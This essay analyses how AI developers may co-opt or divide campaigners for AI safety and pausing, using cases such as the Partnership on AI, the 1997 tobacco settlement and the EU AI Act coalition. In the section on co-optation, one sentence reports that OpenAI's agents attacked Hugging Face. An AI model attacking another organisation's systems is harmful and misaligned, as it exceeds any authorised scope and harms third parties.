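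Someone might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice, win a research prize and join a developer's safety team. The company gains a motivated employee, and that person's friends outside the company may hesitate to protest at its offices. A cultural study can make this kind of influence plausible, but measuring it would require something like a record of what people said about a company before and after it hired them.

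A campaigner quoted in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* complains that effective altruists would once have embraced grassroots campaigning but now want to be part of building AI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they have supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. A reader fairly objected that the complaint generalises about a whole community. Some effective altruists fund protests, and some take jobs at developers because they expect to make the systems safer.

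Employees also lose some freedom to speak. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that most of the interviews Palisade Research published with AI company staff about extinction risk were with former employees. He says current employees face pressure from colleagues and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. In November 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of "dubious firings" and new clauses "gagging staff", in an article listed in its *Archive* (2026).

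Mowshowitz thinks this silence counts against critics who call extinction risk a marketing story or a trick to capture regulators. If the companies wanted to spread the story, they wouldn't discourage their own staff from telling it, and worried employees wouldn't have to resign before speaking. This is a good argument against the cruder version of the theory, but a company might want to control the story without suppressing it. Anthropic told investors in October that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", but an employee who says the same thing might add that Anthropic should stop developing it.

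Staff also influence their employers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argues that AI workers have considerable bargaining power because companies badly need their skills and too few people have them. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Brockman's withdrawn donation is a more recent example. But staff have to win such fights one at a time, which two Google employees called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" when they were opposing a censored search engine for China later in 2018.

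Employees' bargaining power may not last. Rodriguez says in *It's still up to us in 2027* that leading companies are getting closer to handing future AI development to their own models, with only a handful of people involved. If she is right, employees who want to hold their managers to a promise should do it soon.

### Access to models and data

Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company allows it or a law requires it. Rodriguez considers it a real win that Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let independent evaluators see their work and test their models. The evaluators get information that campaigners can't get from public websites, but they may worry that they will lose access to the next model if they publish an embarrassing report.

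In November, 80,000 Hours discussed a report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, under a headline that called the report "redacted". Redactions can protect secrets that would help hackers, but they can also protect a company's reputation, and readers cannot easily tell which. It would help if the contract between the company and the evaluator named who decides on redactions, required a reason for each and allowed the evaluator to object in public.

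Campaigners also get information informally. Hashim and Irwin report that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said a friend at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months and claimed to have inside information. Patel answered that people who really believe this should publish the evidence. Until they do, a campaigner who trusts such a hint is planning around a forecast that outsiders can't check.

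A law can give groups some of the same information without leaving them obliged to developers. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish their safety plans. The companies still write those plans, but a group that criticises one doesn't have to worry about losing access to the next.

### The Partnership on AI

Joint bodies give campaigners a regular chance to argue with companies in person. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies set up in September 2016, brought together more than 90 companies and non-profits to recommend good practice. The digital rights organisation Access Now joined, hoping to influence how companies behaved. Access Now's *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* also said that ethical principles could be only a first step and that governments would need binding safeguards.

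Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society had an increasingly small role in the partnership. It had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Members' views also differed so much that the partnership's publications were not useful to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reports that its leaders had concluded the partnership was unlikely to support one.

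Any body that works by agreement would have the same difficulty. A company that sells facial recognition is very unlikely to endorse a ban on it, so even if no company plots against the ban, the members will tend to discuss how to sell the technology responsibly.

Access Now lost a year of effort but kept its demand, so the partnership did not co-opt it. Its resignation letter gives only one side, and also thanked the partnership for the chance to learn from other members. A fairer test of the partnership would be whether companies changed what they did after its recommendations, and whether they would have done so anyway. Access Now was one of more than 90 members, so its resignation put little pressure on the companies. Several non-profits could have agreed when they joined on what they expected within a year, and left together if they didn't get it.

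Compromising with companies makes more sense on a government committee, because campaigners may get a binding rule in return. The European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, for example, included people from industry and one of Access Now's staff. Belfield noted in 2020 that a European commissioner had strongly indicated that the group's work would form the basis of future AI regulation. Campaigners can also prepare their position without companies present, as the organisers of a meeting in New Orleans chose to do.

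### From pausing to pacing

Companies can also adopt a movement's language. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter about pacing the development of the most advanced systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Astral Codex Ten lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk as also having agreed to "pace the frontier".

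On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI, so "pacing" had lost much of its meaning within three weeks of Amodei's essay.

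A promise to pause AI development is easier to check than a promise to pace it. A company that agrees to pause breaks its promise if it then trains a more powerful model. But if it agrees to pace itself and releases a model after eight months, outsiders would need to know whether it had planned to take six months or ten to tell whether it had slowed down. Without a specific number or an independent judge, the company decides for itself whether it has kept its promise.

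The campaigners had made the confusion more likely. At the London march in February, Transformer reported, Fournes told the crowd that people with many different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". The slogan suited a mixed crowd, but seven months later it also fitted the companies' position. The marchers' more exact demand was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, and the companies did not meet it. Polls can also blur the difference between slowing down and pausing. One that thezvi quotes found nearly eight in ten Americans in favour of "slowing or stopping" AI development, a result that both Anthropic and PauseAI could cite.

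So far the campaigns have mostly kept their demands:

- **PauseAI UK** organised another London march in November, after the pacing pledge and the Accord, and still demanded a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. One marcher asked for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely.
- **ControlAI** rejected pacing as an answer to extinction risk, through Miotti, and went on asking for a ban on superintelligence.
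- **Pull the Plug** still asks for binding citizens' assemblies. Its sign-up page for the December march calls more loosely for "democratic oversight and regulation" and doesn't mention pacing. It says that governments and technology companies should not decide about AI on their own.
- **Astral Codex Ten**, a blog whose author supports PauseAI, was very happy with the pledge but called it one step on a long road, and in the same post encouraged readers to join PauseAI.

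Some employees want to make the pledge firmer. Pamela Mishkin has organised the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff across several companies to hold their chief executives to it, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to start a trade union concerned with safety.

### Co-optation or concession

The case for co-optation begins with the fact that the companies wrote the terms. After facing calls for a pause, they offered a milder measure that they would carry out themselves, and the president then told them to "self-police". An official who wants to avoid a fight can now say that the industry is dealing with the problem, and people who marched because AI seemed to be moving too fast may decide that someone has listened. On this reading, the companies succeed if PauseAI's audience loses interest, even if PauseAI never changes its demand.

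The opposite reading is that the companies gave up something valuable. They had to admit that the speed of AI development is a choice, which makes it harder for them to argue later that nobody can slow it down. Outside evaluators have also now started work. The companies were under pressure, too. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. PauseAI received 681 volunteer sign-ups in the week of that warning, compared with about 100 a week after the July attack. The companies probably worried more about their own staff and the prospect of legislation than about a few hundred volunteers, but the pressure on them makes it hard to see the pledge as a trick they chose freely.

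The pledge does not seem to have calmed everyone down, since some politicians have asked for more rather than less. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, according to thezvi, one senator asked whether to make such self-improvement illegal. Rodriguez wrote at the end of November that Congress had several proposals for slowing the most advanced AI or banning automated AI research. These politicians might have gone further without the pledge, and a few months is too short to judge. But so far the pledge looks more like a weak concession than successful co-optation. It will become co-optation if campaigners start to judge companies by whether they are pacing and stop asking for anything else.

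### A common front against the companies

If developers can steer a movement through so many channels, campaigners could treat the developers' power as their common problem. Supporters of a common front made this case soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, arguing that nearly all the harms people fear from AI have one source, a few companies that can make decisions affecting everybody with hardly any oversight.

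The argument for a coalition is meant to hold whichever camp is right about the technology. If AI systems are "stochastic parrots", a term for programs that imitate language without understanding it, companies are using grand promises about the future to excuse the damage these systems do now. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Restricting research, deflating the hype and giving the public more control would help in both cases. The two camps could therefore back the same measures, such as competition law, liability for harmful outputs, copyright suits and controls on computing power. They would not merge, and each would continue its own research.

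The obvious objection is that the size of the danger matters. If AI can't cause a catastrophe, its benefits might well outweigh its harms, and people should deal with those harms one by one. They might, for instance, ban AI from commanding nuclear weapons without trying to stop the companies altogether. Supporters reply that they are addressing people who already think the present course is too dangerous. That is reasonable for recruiting campaigners, but it won't persuade an undecided legislator. The argument also largely leaves out governments. The US and China both want AI for military reasons, and they would still want it if OpenAI were weaker.

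Others reply that some safety gains need the companies' cooperation. Evaluators need access to unreleased models, and only developers can change how they train their systems. Advocates of a common front partly agree, because they think technical safety methods have made existing systems behave more ethically. A researcher who publicly calls a company reckless may find it harder to get those methods adopted.

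A coalition can handle this conflict by dividing the work. Evaluators can stay out of the campaign and keep their access, while unions, parents and PauseAI argue for laws that would require companies to grant it. The campaigners would have to tolerate allies who are polite to the companies, and the evaluators would have to publish what they find. A unified movement would struggle to do both jobs, because its leaders would be negotiating with a company for access while attacking it.

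A coalition that opposes the largest companies can also be influenced by commercial interests. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, presents itself as humanity's answer to the lobbyists of "Big AI". Its work includes designing alternative AI systems and encouraging demand for them. Any member that hoped to sell such systems would have a commercial reason to prefer some rules to others.

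### Which form is more exposed

Jobs at AI developers and access to their models probably threaten a unified movement more than a coalition. Many AI safety researchers expect to work for Anthropic or need to test its next model, but few nurses, priests or neighbours of a data centre do. If those researchers led a unified movement, their caution towards developers would restrain the nurses too, while in a coalition it would restrain only the researchers' own organisations.

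Joint bodies threaten a coalition more than they threaten a unified movement, because a company can invite the coalition members it finds easiest to deal with and then say it has consulted civil society. A unified movement chooses its own representative and can walk out as a whole. Coalition members could do the same by agreeing on who attends and when they would all leave, but an ambitious group might still accept a private invitation.

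Donations are a danger to both unified movements and coalitions. A donor who provides half of a unified movement's budget can endanger all its work by leaving, but the leaders can anticipate this, publish their accounts and limit how much they take from any one source. Coalition members can't limit what other members accept, so a developer could make the most agreeable member ten times richer than the rest. Selective funding is therefore probably harder for a coalition to resist, though the coalition can at least require members to disclose gifts from AI companies and their staff.

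Language borrowed from developers does the most damage where a movement's demand is vague. Coalitions usually have this weakness, because many groups can agree to a phrase like "slow down" more easily than to a treaty with a specific limit. PauseAI's single demand and messaging rules protect it well, as long as its leaders keep to that demand. If they decided that pacing was good enough, chapters that disagreed could not campaign against the decision under PauseAI's name, although ControlAI, as a separate organisation, could do so immediately.

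## Separate deals between companies and campaign groups

A company facing several campaign groups can give one of them part of what it wants and hope that the others are then too weak to win anything. Such a deal may do a lot of good for the people that group represents, but it may also deprive the group's allies of a bigger victory.

### What a company gets from a partner

Wal-Mart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005 to reduce its effect on the environment, and two years later the charity opened an office in the company's home town. Baron, Neale and Rao write in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) that Wal-Mart gained expert advice, a better reputation and some protection from more confrontational environmentalists. Critics find it harder to portray a company as reckless while a well-known charity is helping it.

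A deal with one campaign group rarely protects a company from all protest. Staples, an office supplies retailer, agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor a pledge to preserve forests, but the Rainforest Action Network still protested at its shops. The network had earlier targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems. Citigroup and three other banks responded by setting their own standards, the Equator Principles, and a decade later 80 banks in 34 countries followed them. A concession by one company can therefore spread through an industry, although the number of banks doesn't show how many projects changed.

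### A model of moderates and militants

Baron and colleagues built a model with two companies and two campaign groups. The companies sell technology for tracking internet users, and both groups want better privacy. The moderate group will work with only one company, and its endorsement is worth $20 to that company. The militant group attacks the other company and does it $30 of harm. The companies compete for the moderate group by offering privacy protections, which Baron and colleagues measure by the profit a company would lose by providing them.

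A company that offers $40 and wins the endorsement ends up $20 worse off. If it loses, it is $30 worse off, so it should be willing to offer more. At $50, it is $30 worse off whether it wins or loses. Competition pushes both companies' offers to that figure, which is the value of the endorsement ($20) plus the harm they want to avoid ($30). If the militants could do $45 of harm, the offers would rise to $65.

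The moderates therefore profit from a threat they don't make, which is the radical flank effect working through bargaining. They could even profit from funding the militants. In the model, a $10 donation raises the harm the militants can do from $30 to $45, and the offers go up by $15.

Baron and colleagues also had people play these roles online, and 837 of them gave usable answers. Offers rose with the threatened harm, partly because the researchers had excluded anyone who lowered an offer as the harm increased. About two-thirds of the people playing the moderate group gave money to the militants. When they chose a partner, 69% picked the company that already had a basic privacy policy, although the offers they saw from the two companies were equally good on average. The people playing that company also offered less. An AI developer with a reputation for caution might likewise win a group's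 endorsement with a smaller concession than its rivals would need.

The players were paid volunteers, not campaigners or executives, and Baron and colleagues didn't intend the experiment as a test of the theory. The model also leaves out the main worry about separate deals, that a deal with one group could hurt another, because its two groups want the same thing. In the model, two companies compete for one group, but when one company faces many groups, the groups may compete with each other.

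### An invented example

Suppose five groups want an AI developer to accept strict rules that would cost it £100 million. The groups exert 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units of pressure, 100 in total, and the company will accept the rules only if it faces at least 60. All these numbers are invented.

Settling with one group doesn't help the company, because even if the strongest group leaves, the others still exert 70. The company has to remove more than 40, so it needs at least two deals. It could settle with the groups of 30 and 15, which would leave 55. Settling with the groups of 30 and 10 would not be enough, because exactly 60 would remain.

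Once the group of 30 has agreed, the company needs a deal with only one of the groups of 25, 20 or 15. Each of them knows that if it asks for too much, the company will go to another. The company might therefore settle with the first group for a concession worth £15 million and with the second for one worth £5 million. It would save £80 million, and the other three groups would get nothing.

In a unified movement, one settlement would spare the company the full £100 million. That is convenient for the company, but it would have no other group to negotiate with. Any settlement below £100 million would save it money, so a tough leader could ask for £90 million. A timid leader might accept £20 million, and then no other group would be left to continue the campaign.

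A coalition is safer if its strength is evenly spread. If ten groups each exerted 10 units of pressure, the company would need five deals and would struggle to keep that many secret.

The groups can also promise one another not to make separate deals. If all five keep the promise, the company accepts the rules. They can withstand one breach, but two could defeat them. However, if the groups of 30, 20 and 10, which add up to 60, are reliable, the other two can't do much damage.

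A group may break the pledge because it expects another group to. If the group of 30 seems about to settle, the group of 20 can keep the pledge and perhaps get nothing, or make its own deal and get something. A rumour could therefore break up a coalition whose members would all have preferred to hold out.

Allies may also disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose a group values the full rules at 100 and the company's offer at 30. It should hold out only if it thinks the chance of winning the full rules is above 30%. An ally who puts the chance at 60% may regard the group as a traitor for accepting the offer, even though both are acting in good faith.

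### The tobacco settlement of 1997

American anti-smoking campaigners disagreed in much this way over a deal with the cigarette companies. In 1994, Mississippi became the first state to sue the companies for the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 41 states had sued by the end of 1997. Pertschuk explains in *Smoke in Their Eyes* that these lawsuits were more dangerous to the companies than earlier ones because jurors tended to think that smokers had known the risks, but could hardly say that about taxpayers.

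Pertschuk, a campaigner who had once chaired the Federal Trade Commission, began to take a deal with the tobacco companies seriously in April 1996. The historian Richard Kluger had proposed in the New York Times Magazine that Congress protect the companies from lawsuits over the harm cigarettes cause. In return, they would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pertschuk found immunity galling, but no victim had won a cent in thirty years of lawsuits, and federal regulation was the policy he wanted most.

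Some state attorneys general were already interested in a settlement. According to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998), news of secret talks with the companies came out that summer, and health campaigners united in condemning the talks. The negotiators resumed them in secret. In April 1997 the public learned that Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the talks as an adviser to the attorneys general.

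PBS reports that the White House insisted on including Myers in the tobacco settlement talks so that somebody would speak for public health. Novelli and Myers (1997), in *Tobacco Settlement Talks*, gave much the same reason for his taking part. According to Multinational Monitor, colleagues had begged him to stay out. Some rightly feared that people would mistake his presence for the whole movement's approval.

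The negotiators announced a proposal on 20 June 1997. *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) sets out its terms. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation. They would stop outdoor advertising and pay fines if smoking among minors didn't fall by 60% in ten years. In exchange, the law would end the state lawsuits and all class actions, in which many people sue together. Individuals could still sue, but they could not seek punitive damages for past misconduct, and the law would limit what the companies paid out each year.

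Only Congress could put these terms into effect, but it needed the companies' consent because the US constitution limits the government's power to restrict advertising. The companies would have waived some of their rights by contract, a concession campaigners could not have got from Congress alone.

Opponents thought the deal conceded far too much to the companies. *A Public Health Analysis of the Proposed Resolution* estimates that the companies would have escaped $150 billion to $200 billion in liability at a cost of $6 billion to $7 billion. Taxpayers would have covered 30% to 40% of the payments, because the companies could deduct them from their taxes. The fine for failing to reduce smoking among minors would have come to about five cents a pack.

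### Two health coalitions and a failed bill

By the autumn of 1997 the health groups had formed two rival coalitions. Myers's centre organised ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. ENACT's priority was a national law, and it was willing to consider some legal protection for the companies. The other coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, grew to more than 350 organisations, many of them local. It had very little money and rejected any special protection for the companies.

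The coalitions spent much of their time fighting each other. In February 1998 the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler held a press conference to show that health groups were united against legal protection. Five members of ENACT surprised them by releasing a letter that accepted limited protection.

That spring Senator John McCain put forward a bill that was tougher on the companies than the June proposal, and a Senate committee approved it by 19 votes to 1. The companies then withdrew their support. CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* reports that the cost had risen to at least $516 billion and that the bill no longer banned class actions. The companies spent $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as another case of "tax and spend", and the health groups couldn't afford to reply.

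In the Senate, Save Lives campaigned for an amendment against legal protection. Some Republicans supported it because they hoped it would lead to the bill's defeat. After four weeks of debate, the bill's supporters did not have the 60 votes needed to force a final vote, and on 17 June 1998 the Senate sent the bill back to committee. Both coalitions condemned the result, although some members of Save Lives were privately relieved.

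Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately with the tobacco companies for about $36 billion in total, without protecting the companies from other lawsuits. Minnesota also forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. The settlements entitled states that had settled early to any better terms that later states won. A similar clause could help an AI coalition, since a member that settled early would still want its allies to hold out for more.

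In November 1998 the other 46 states reached a joint agreement with the companies. The table compares it with the two earlier plans.

| | June 1997 proposal | McCain bill, 1998 | States' agreement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | At least $516 billion in the committee's version | More than $200 billion |
| State lawsuits | Ended | States could choose to settle | Ended |
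| Class actions | Banned | Banned only for claims based on addiction | Still allowed |
| Limit on yearly damages | A third of the annual payment | $8 billion in the version the Senate debated | None |
| FDA regulation | Yes, with restrictions | Yes, with stronger powers | None |

Most of the states' money went on ordinary spending and tax cuts, according to the ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke*.

### Who was right about tobacco

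Pertschuk thinks the movement wasted a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a sympathetic review of his book, says he blames its leaders' conflicting visions. One leader, the scientist Stanton Glantz, publicly attacked Myers, and some activists handed out "wanted" posters with Myers's picture. Pertschuk accepts that Myers made things worse by not keeping other health advocates informed.

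In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review named after Pertschuk's book, Shatenstein says Pertschuk lets Myers off too lightly. Myers had decided to attend in secret and on his own authority. Many former allies felt betrayed and would no longer follow him.

Both sides relied on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Supporters of the deal argued that the right to sue was worth little because the companies almost never lost in court, but the four states soon won billions. Opponents said the FDA already had authority over tobacco, so the companies were offering nothing new. In August 1998 an appeals court ruled that it did not, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2000. Congress didn't grant that authority until 2009, in a law that Philip Morris supported.

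The bill's failure delayed federal regulation of tobacco by about eleven years, but smokers kept the right to bring class actions. It's difficult to say which mattered more. Under the 1997 proposal, the FDA would also have faced special hurdles before it could restrict nicotine.

Greater unity might not have saved the bill. Bloch and colleagues agree that the divisions did harm, but they mostly blame the companies' money and their allies in Congress. Bloch held a post in Save Lives, so their account is not neutral. Still, the companies supported only the original terms, which few health groups liked. A movement united behind those terms might have got them through Congress in 1997, but the companies would probably have fought stronger terms just as hard even if the movement had united behind them.

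Myers had little leverage of his own, because the lawsuits belonged to the states and to private claimants. He could make the deal look respectable, but that depended on other health groups accepting him as their representative. An AI campaigner invited to secret talks would be in a similar position if the pressure on the company came mainly from prosecutors, employees or somebody else's lawsuit.

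### The US Climate Action Partnership

Environmental groups tried a more open alliance with companies in 2007. The fossil fuel industry had helped to defeat earlier bills for cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Bartosiewicz and Miley explain that this time the groups invited industry to take part. The alliance, called the US Climate Action Partnership, had 32 members by the end of 2008. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate dropped the idea the following year.

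Skocpol (2013) argues in *Naming the Problem* that the partnership focused on bargaining with Congress and neglected to build public support. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the environmental groups had expected their business partners to bring crucial Republican votes, but the votes didn't come. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* largely agrees but points out that many others also failed to see how radical the Republicans were becoming. Business no longer had the most influence in the party.

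The alliance between companies and climate groups helped to get a bill through one chamber, which is more than most climate campaigns had managed. But the groups had compromised to win partners who could not deliver the votes they needed. Before AI campaigners soften a bill to get a developer's support, they should ask which legislators would change their votes as a result.

### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

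In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on children and chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology industry groups had opposed the bill. Common Sense Media then planned a state ballot measure on the issue, and OpenAI prepared a rival one.

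CalMatters (2026) reports that, under each text, the measure with more votes would prevail. OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans on the AI systems that children could use.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to estimate users' ages and ban them from aiming advertising at children, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026), which says it wrote the text, adds that the measure would stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them. Independent auditors would check chatbots for risks to children and report to the state's attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce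 joint California ballot initiative*.

Both sides had good reasons to settle. With two measures on the ballot, each side would have had to pay for a campaign against the other, and confused voters might have rejected both measures. Common Sense Media could have lost to a much richer opponent, and OpenAI could have ended up with the stricter measure.

Under the deal, OpenAI agreed to support audits and other duties that would also apply to its competitors. In return, Common Sense Media gave up the chance to put its own version to voters. OpenAI could also present itself as a partner in child safety only three months after the veto. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the compromise the strongest measure of its kind in the nation's history, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

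Other campaigners disagreed. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. Their objection resembles the main one to the tobacco deal. When an agreement makes it harder to hold a company responsible, much of the burden falls on people who had no part in the negotiations, such as families whose children a chatbot has already harmed.

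Unlike Myers, Common Sense Media had leverage of its own, because it could have gone ahead with its rival measure. It also published the agreement well before any vote, so critics had time to object. But the announcement did not protect any children by itself, because the measure still needed enough verified signatures by 25 June 2026 to reach the ballot and would then have needed a majority of the vote.

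Neither version dealt with jobs or extinction, so groups worried about those subjects lost little directly. But they could still lose if legislators decided that OpenAI had answered the public's main complaint about AI.

### California's audit laws

A mild law doesn't necessarily result from a separate deal. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on checking AI systems. Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess them, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

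Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary, which suits developers. But the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, said in a California State Senate press release that it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, so the idea did not come only from the companies. A list of the bills' supporters and opponents would not show whether a developer and a campaign group had made a separate deal, because they can back the same bill for different reasons. Evidence of a deal would be a group dropping a stronger demand, such as compulsory audits, in return for a company's support.

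The laws give California a set of outside assessors who must meet public standards, but a developer expecting a bad result can decline to be assessed under SB 813. Campaigners could get round this by making an assessment, with published results, a condition of any agreement they negotiate. Allies who took no part in the negotiations could then check whether the company had kept to the agreement.

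## AI coalitions since 2023

Most joint efforts by AI campaigners so far have been letters, declarations and marches. The campaigners have had only a few years to learn to work together, whereas American health groups had campaigned against smoking for decades before the 1997 proposal divided them. The table compares seven joint efforts.

| Attempt | Members | Demand | Who decides | Place of industry | Change in law or company conduct by late November 2026 |
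|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 individuals | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | The Future of Life Institute wrote the text | Elon Musk and some company staff signed | No developer paused |
| Coalition on the EU's AI Act, from 2021 | 150 organisations at one point | Bans on some uses of AI, and rights for the people it affects | About ten groups drafted; the rest chose whether to sign | Outside, lobbying for weaker rules | Parts of several demands became law |
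| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Individuals, many of them famous | A ban until certain conditions are met | The Future of Life Institute organised it | No head of a leading developer signed | No ban |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 908 people and 313 organisations | 33 principles | Workshops, then a meeting of about 90 people | Kept out of the meeting; an executive signed later | No law clearly due to it |
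| Pro-Human AI Coalition, September 2026 | More than 50 organisations | Five areas of work | A steering committee of five organisations | Technology and investment groups belong | Probably too early to expect any |
| London march, February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Each group had its own | Each group's organisers | Target of the march | No chief executive backed a pause |
| San Francisco march, March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, with members of other groups | Company heads should commit to a pause | The organisers | Target, though former tech workers marched | No company committed |

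### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter and then invited people to sign it. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also asked for audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

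The number of signatures was only a rough guide to support, because at first anyone could type in any name. Someone added the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter within days. Its first footnote cited their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", but they thought the letter ignored the harms that mattered most. They said companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, spreading synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. The four researchers also objected to the letter's talk of "digital minds", which they thought drew attention away from the people who decide to build and sell these systems. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and designs.

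Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the letter covered the right subjects but focused on a speculative version of each. For example, its signatories asked whether machines would take every job, when companies were already using artists' work without paying them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a pause could contain a technology that was getting cheaper to copy.

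The two sides agreed more about remedies than about dangers. Gebru and her colleagues supported the call for watermarks, and both sides wanted outsiders to be able to examine AI systems. They might have agreed on a shorter text about disclosure and labels, but the institute had already published its own text, so the critics could only sign it or object.

Musk's signature on the pause letter gave people another reason for suspicion, because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month and a pause would have given it time to catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but in May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement named no action, so signing it committed them to very little.

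No laboratory paused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. The letter had more effect on politicians. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, called some of the letter's claims alarmist but shared its concern about the speed of development and promised rules for the most general models. ChatGPT had already made those models hard for legislators to ignore, so the letter deserves at most part of the credit.

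### The coalition on the EU's AI Act

European campaigners had started earlier and worked differently. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that November more than a hundred organisations published a joint list of changes they wanted. About ten of them drafted it, including Access Now, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, coordinated the work. Other organisations decided whether to sign each text, and 150 signed a statement in July 2023.

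In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position close to several of the coalition's demands. National governments, which wanted more freedom for their police forces, then negotiated weaker versions of many of them. The two sides reached a deal that December, and the Act became law in 2024.

| What the coalition wanted | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| No facial recognition or similar identification in public places | No live use at all; later searches of recordings only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval | Police may use it live for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes |
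| No emotion recognition | A ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | A ban in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| No predictive policing | A ban on systems that use profiling, location or past crimes | A ban only on judging a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality |
| An assessment of the effect on people's rights before anyone uses a high-risk system | A duty on most users of such systems | A duty on public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers |
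| A public register of where authorities use high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, but police and migration entries are not public |

The coalition was not solely responsible for the Parliament's position. Members had passed a resolution against automated facial recognition in public places in October 2021, a month before the joint statement. Campaigners had lobbied them on that subject too, but many members probably needed little persuading.

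Some members of the coalition gained more than others. Disability groups won a duty on developers to make high-risk systems accessible. Migrants' groups did much worse, since border officials may still use emotion recognition and the public cannot see the register's entries on migration. The coalition still stayed together, and in April 2024 its leading members jointly concluded that the Act had failed to set a gold standard for human rights.

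Companies did not help draft the coalition's texts and lobbied officials on their own behalf. OpenAI told the Commission in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, according to documents that Time magazine obtained.

AI safety groups also tried to influence the Act, mostly on their own. The Future of Life Institute wanted it to cover general-purpose models. So did Gebru and researchers at the AI Now Institute, who helped write a brief on the subject about two weeks after Gebru attacked the pause letter. The final Act makes developers of the most powerful models test them and report serious incidents. The two camps were arguing in public but pushed for much the same change, without forming a coalition or, apparently, planning it together.

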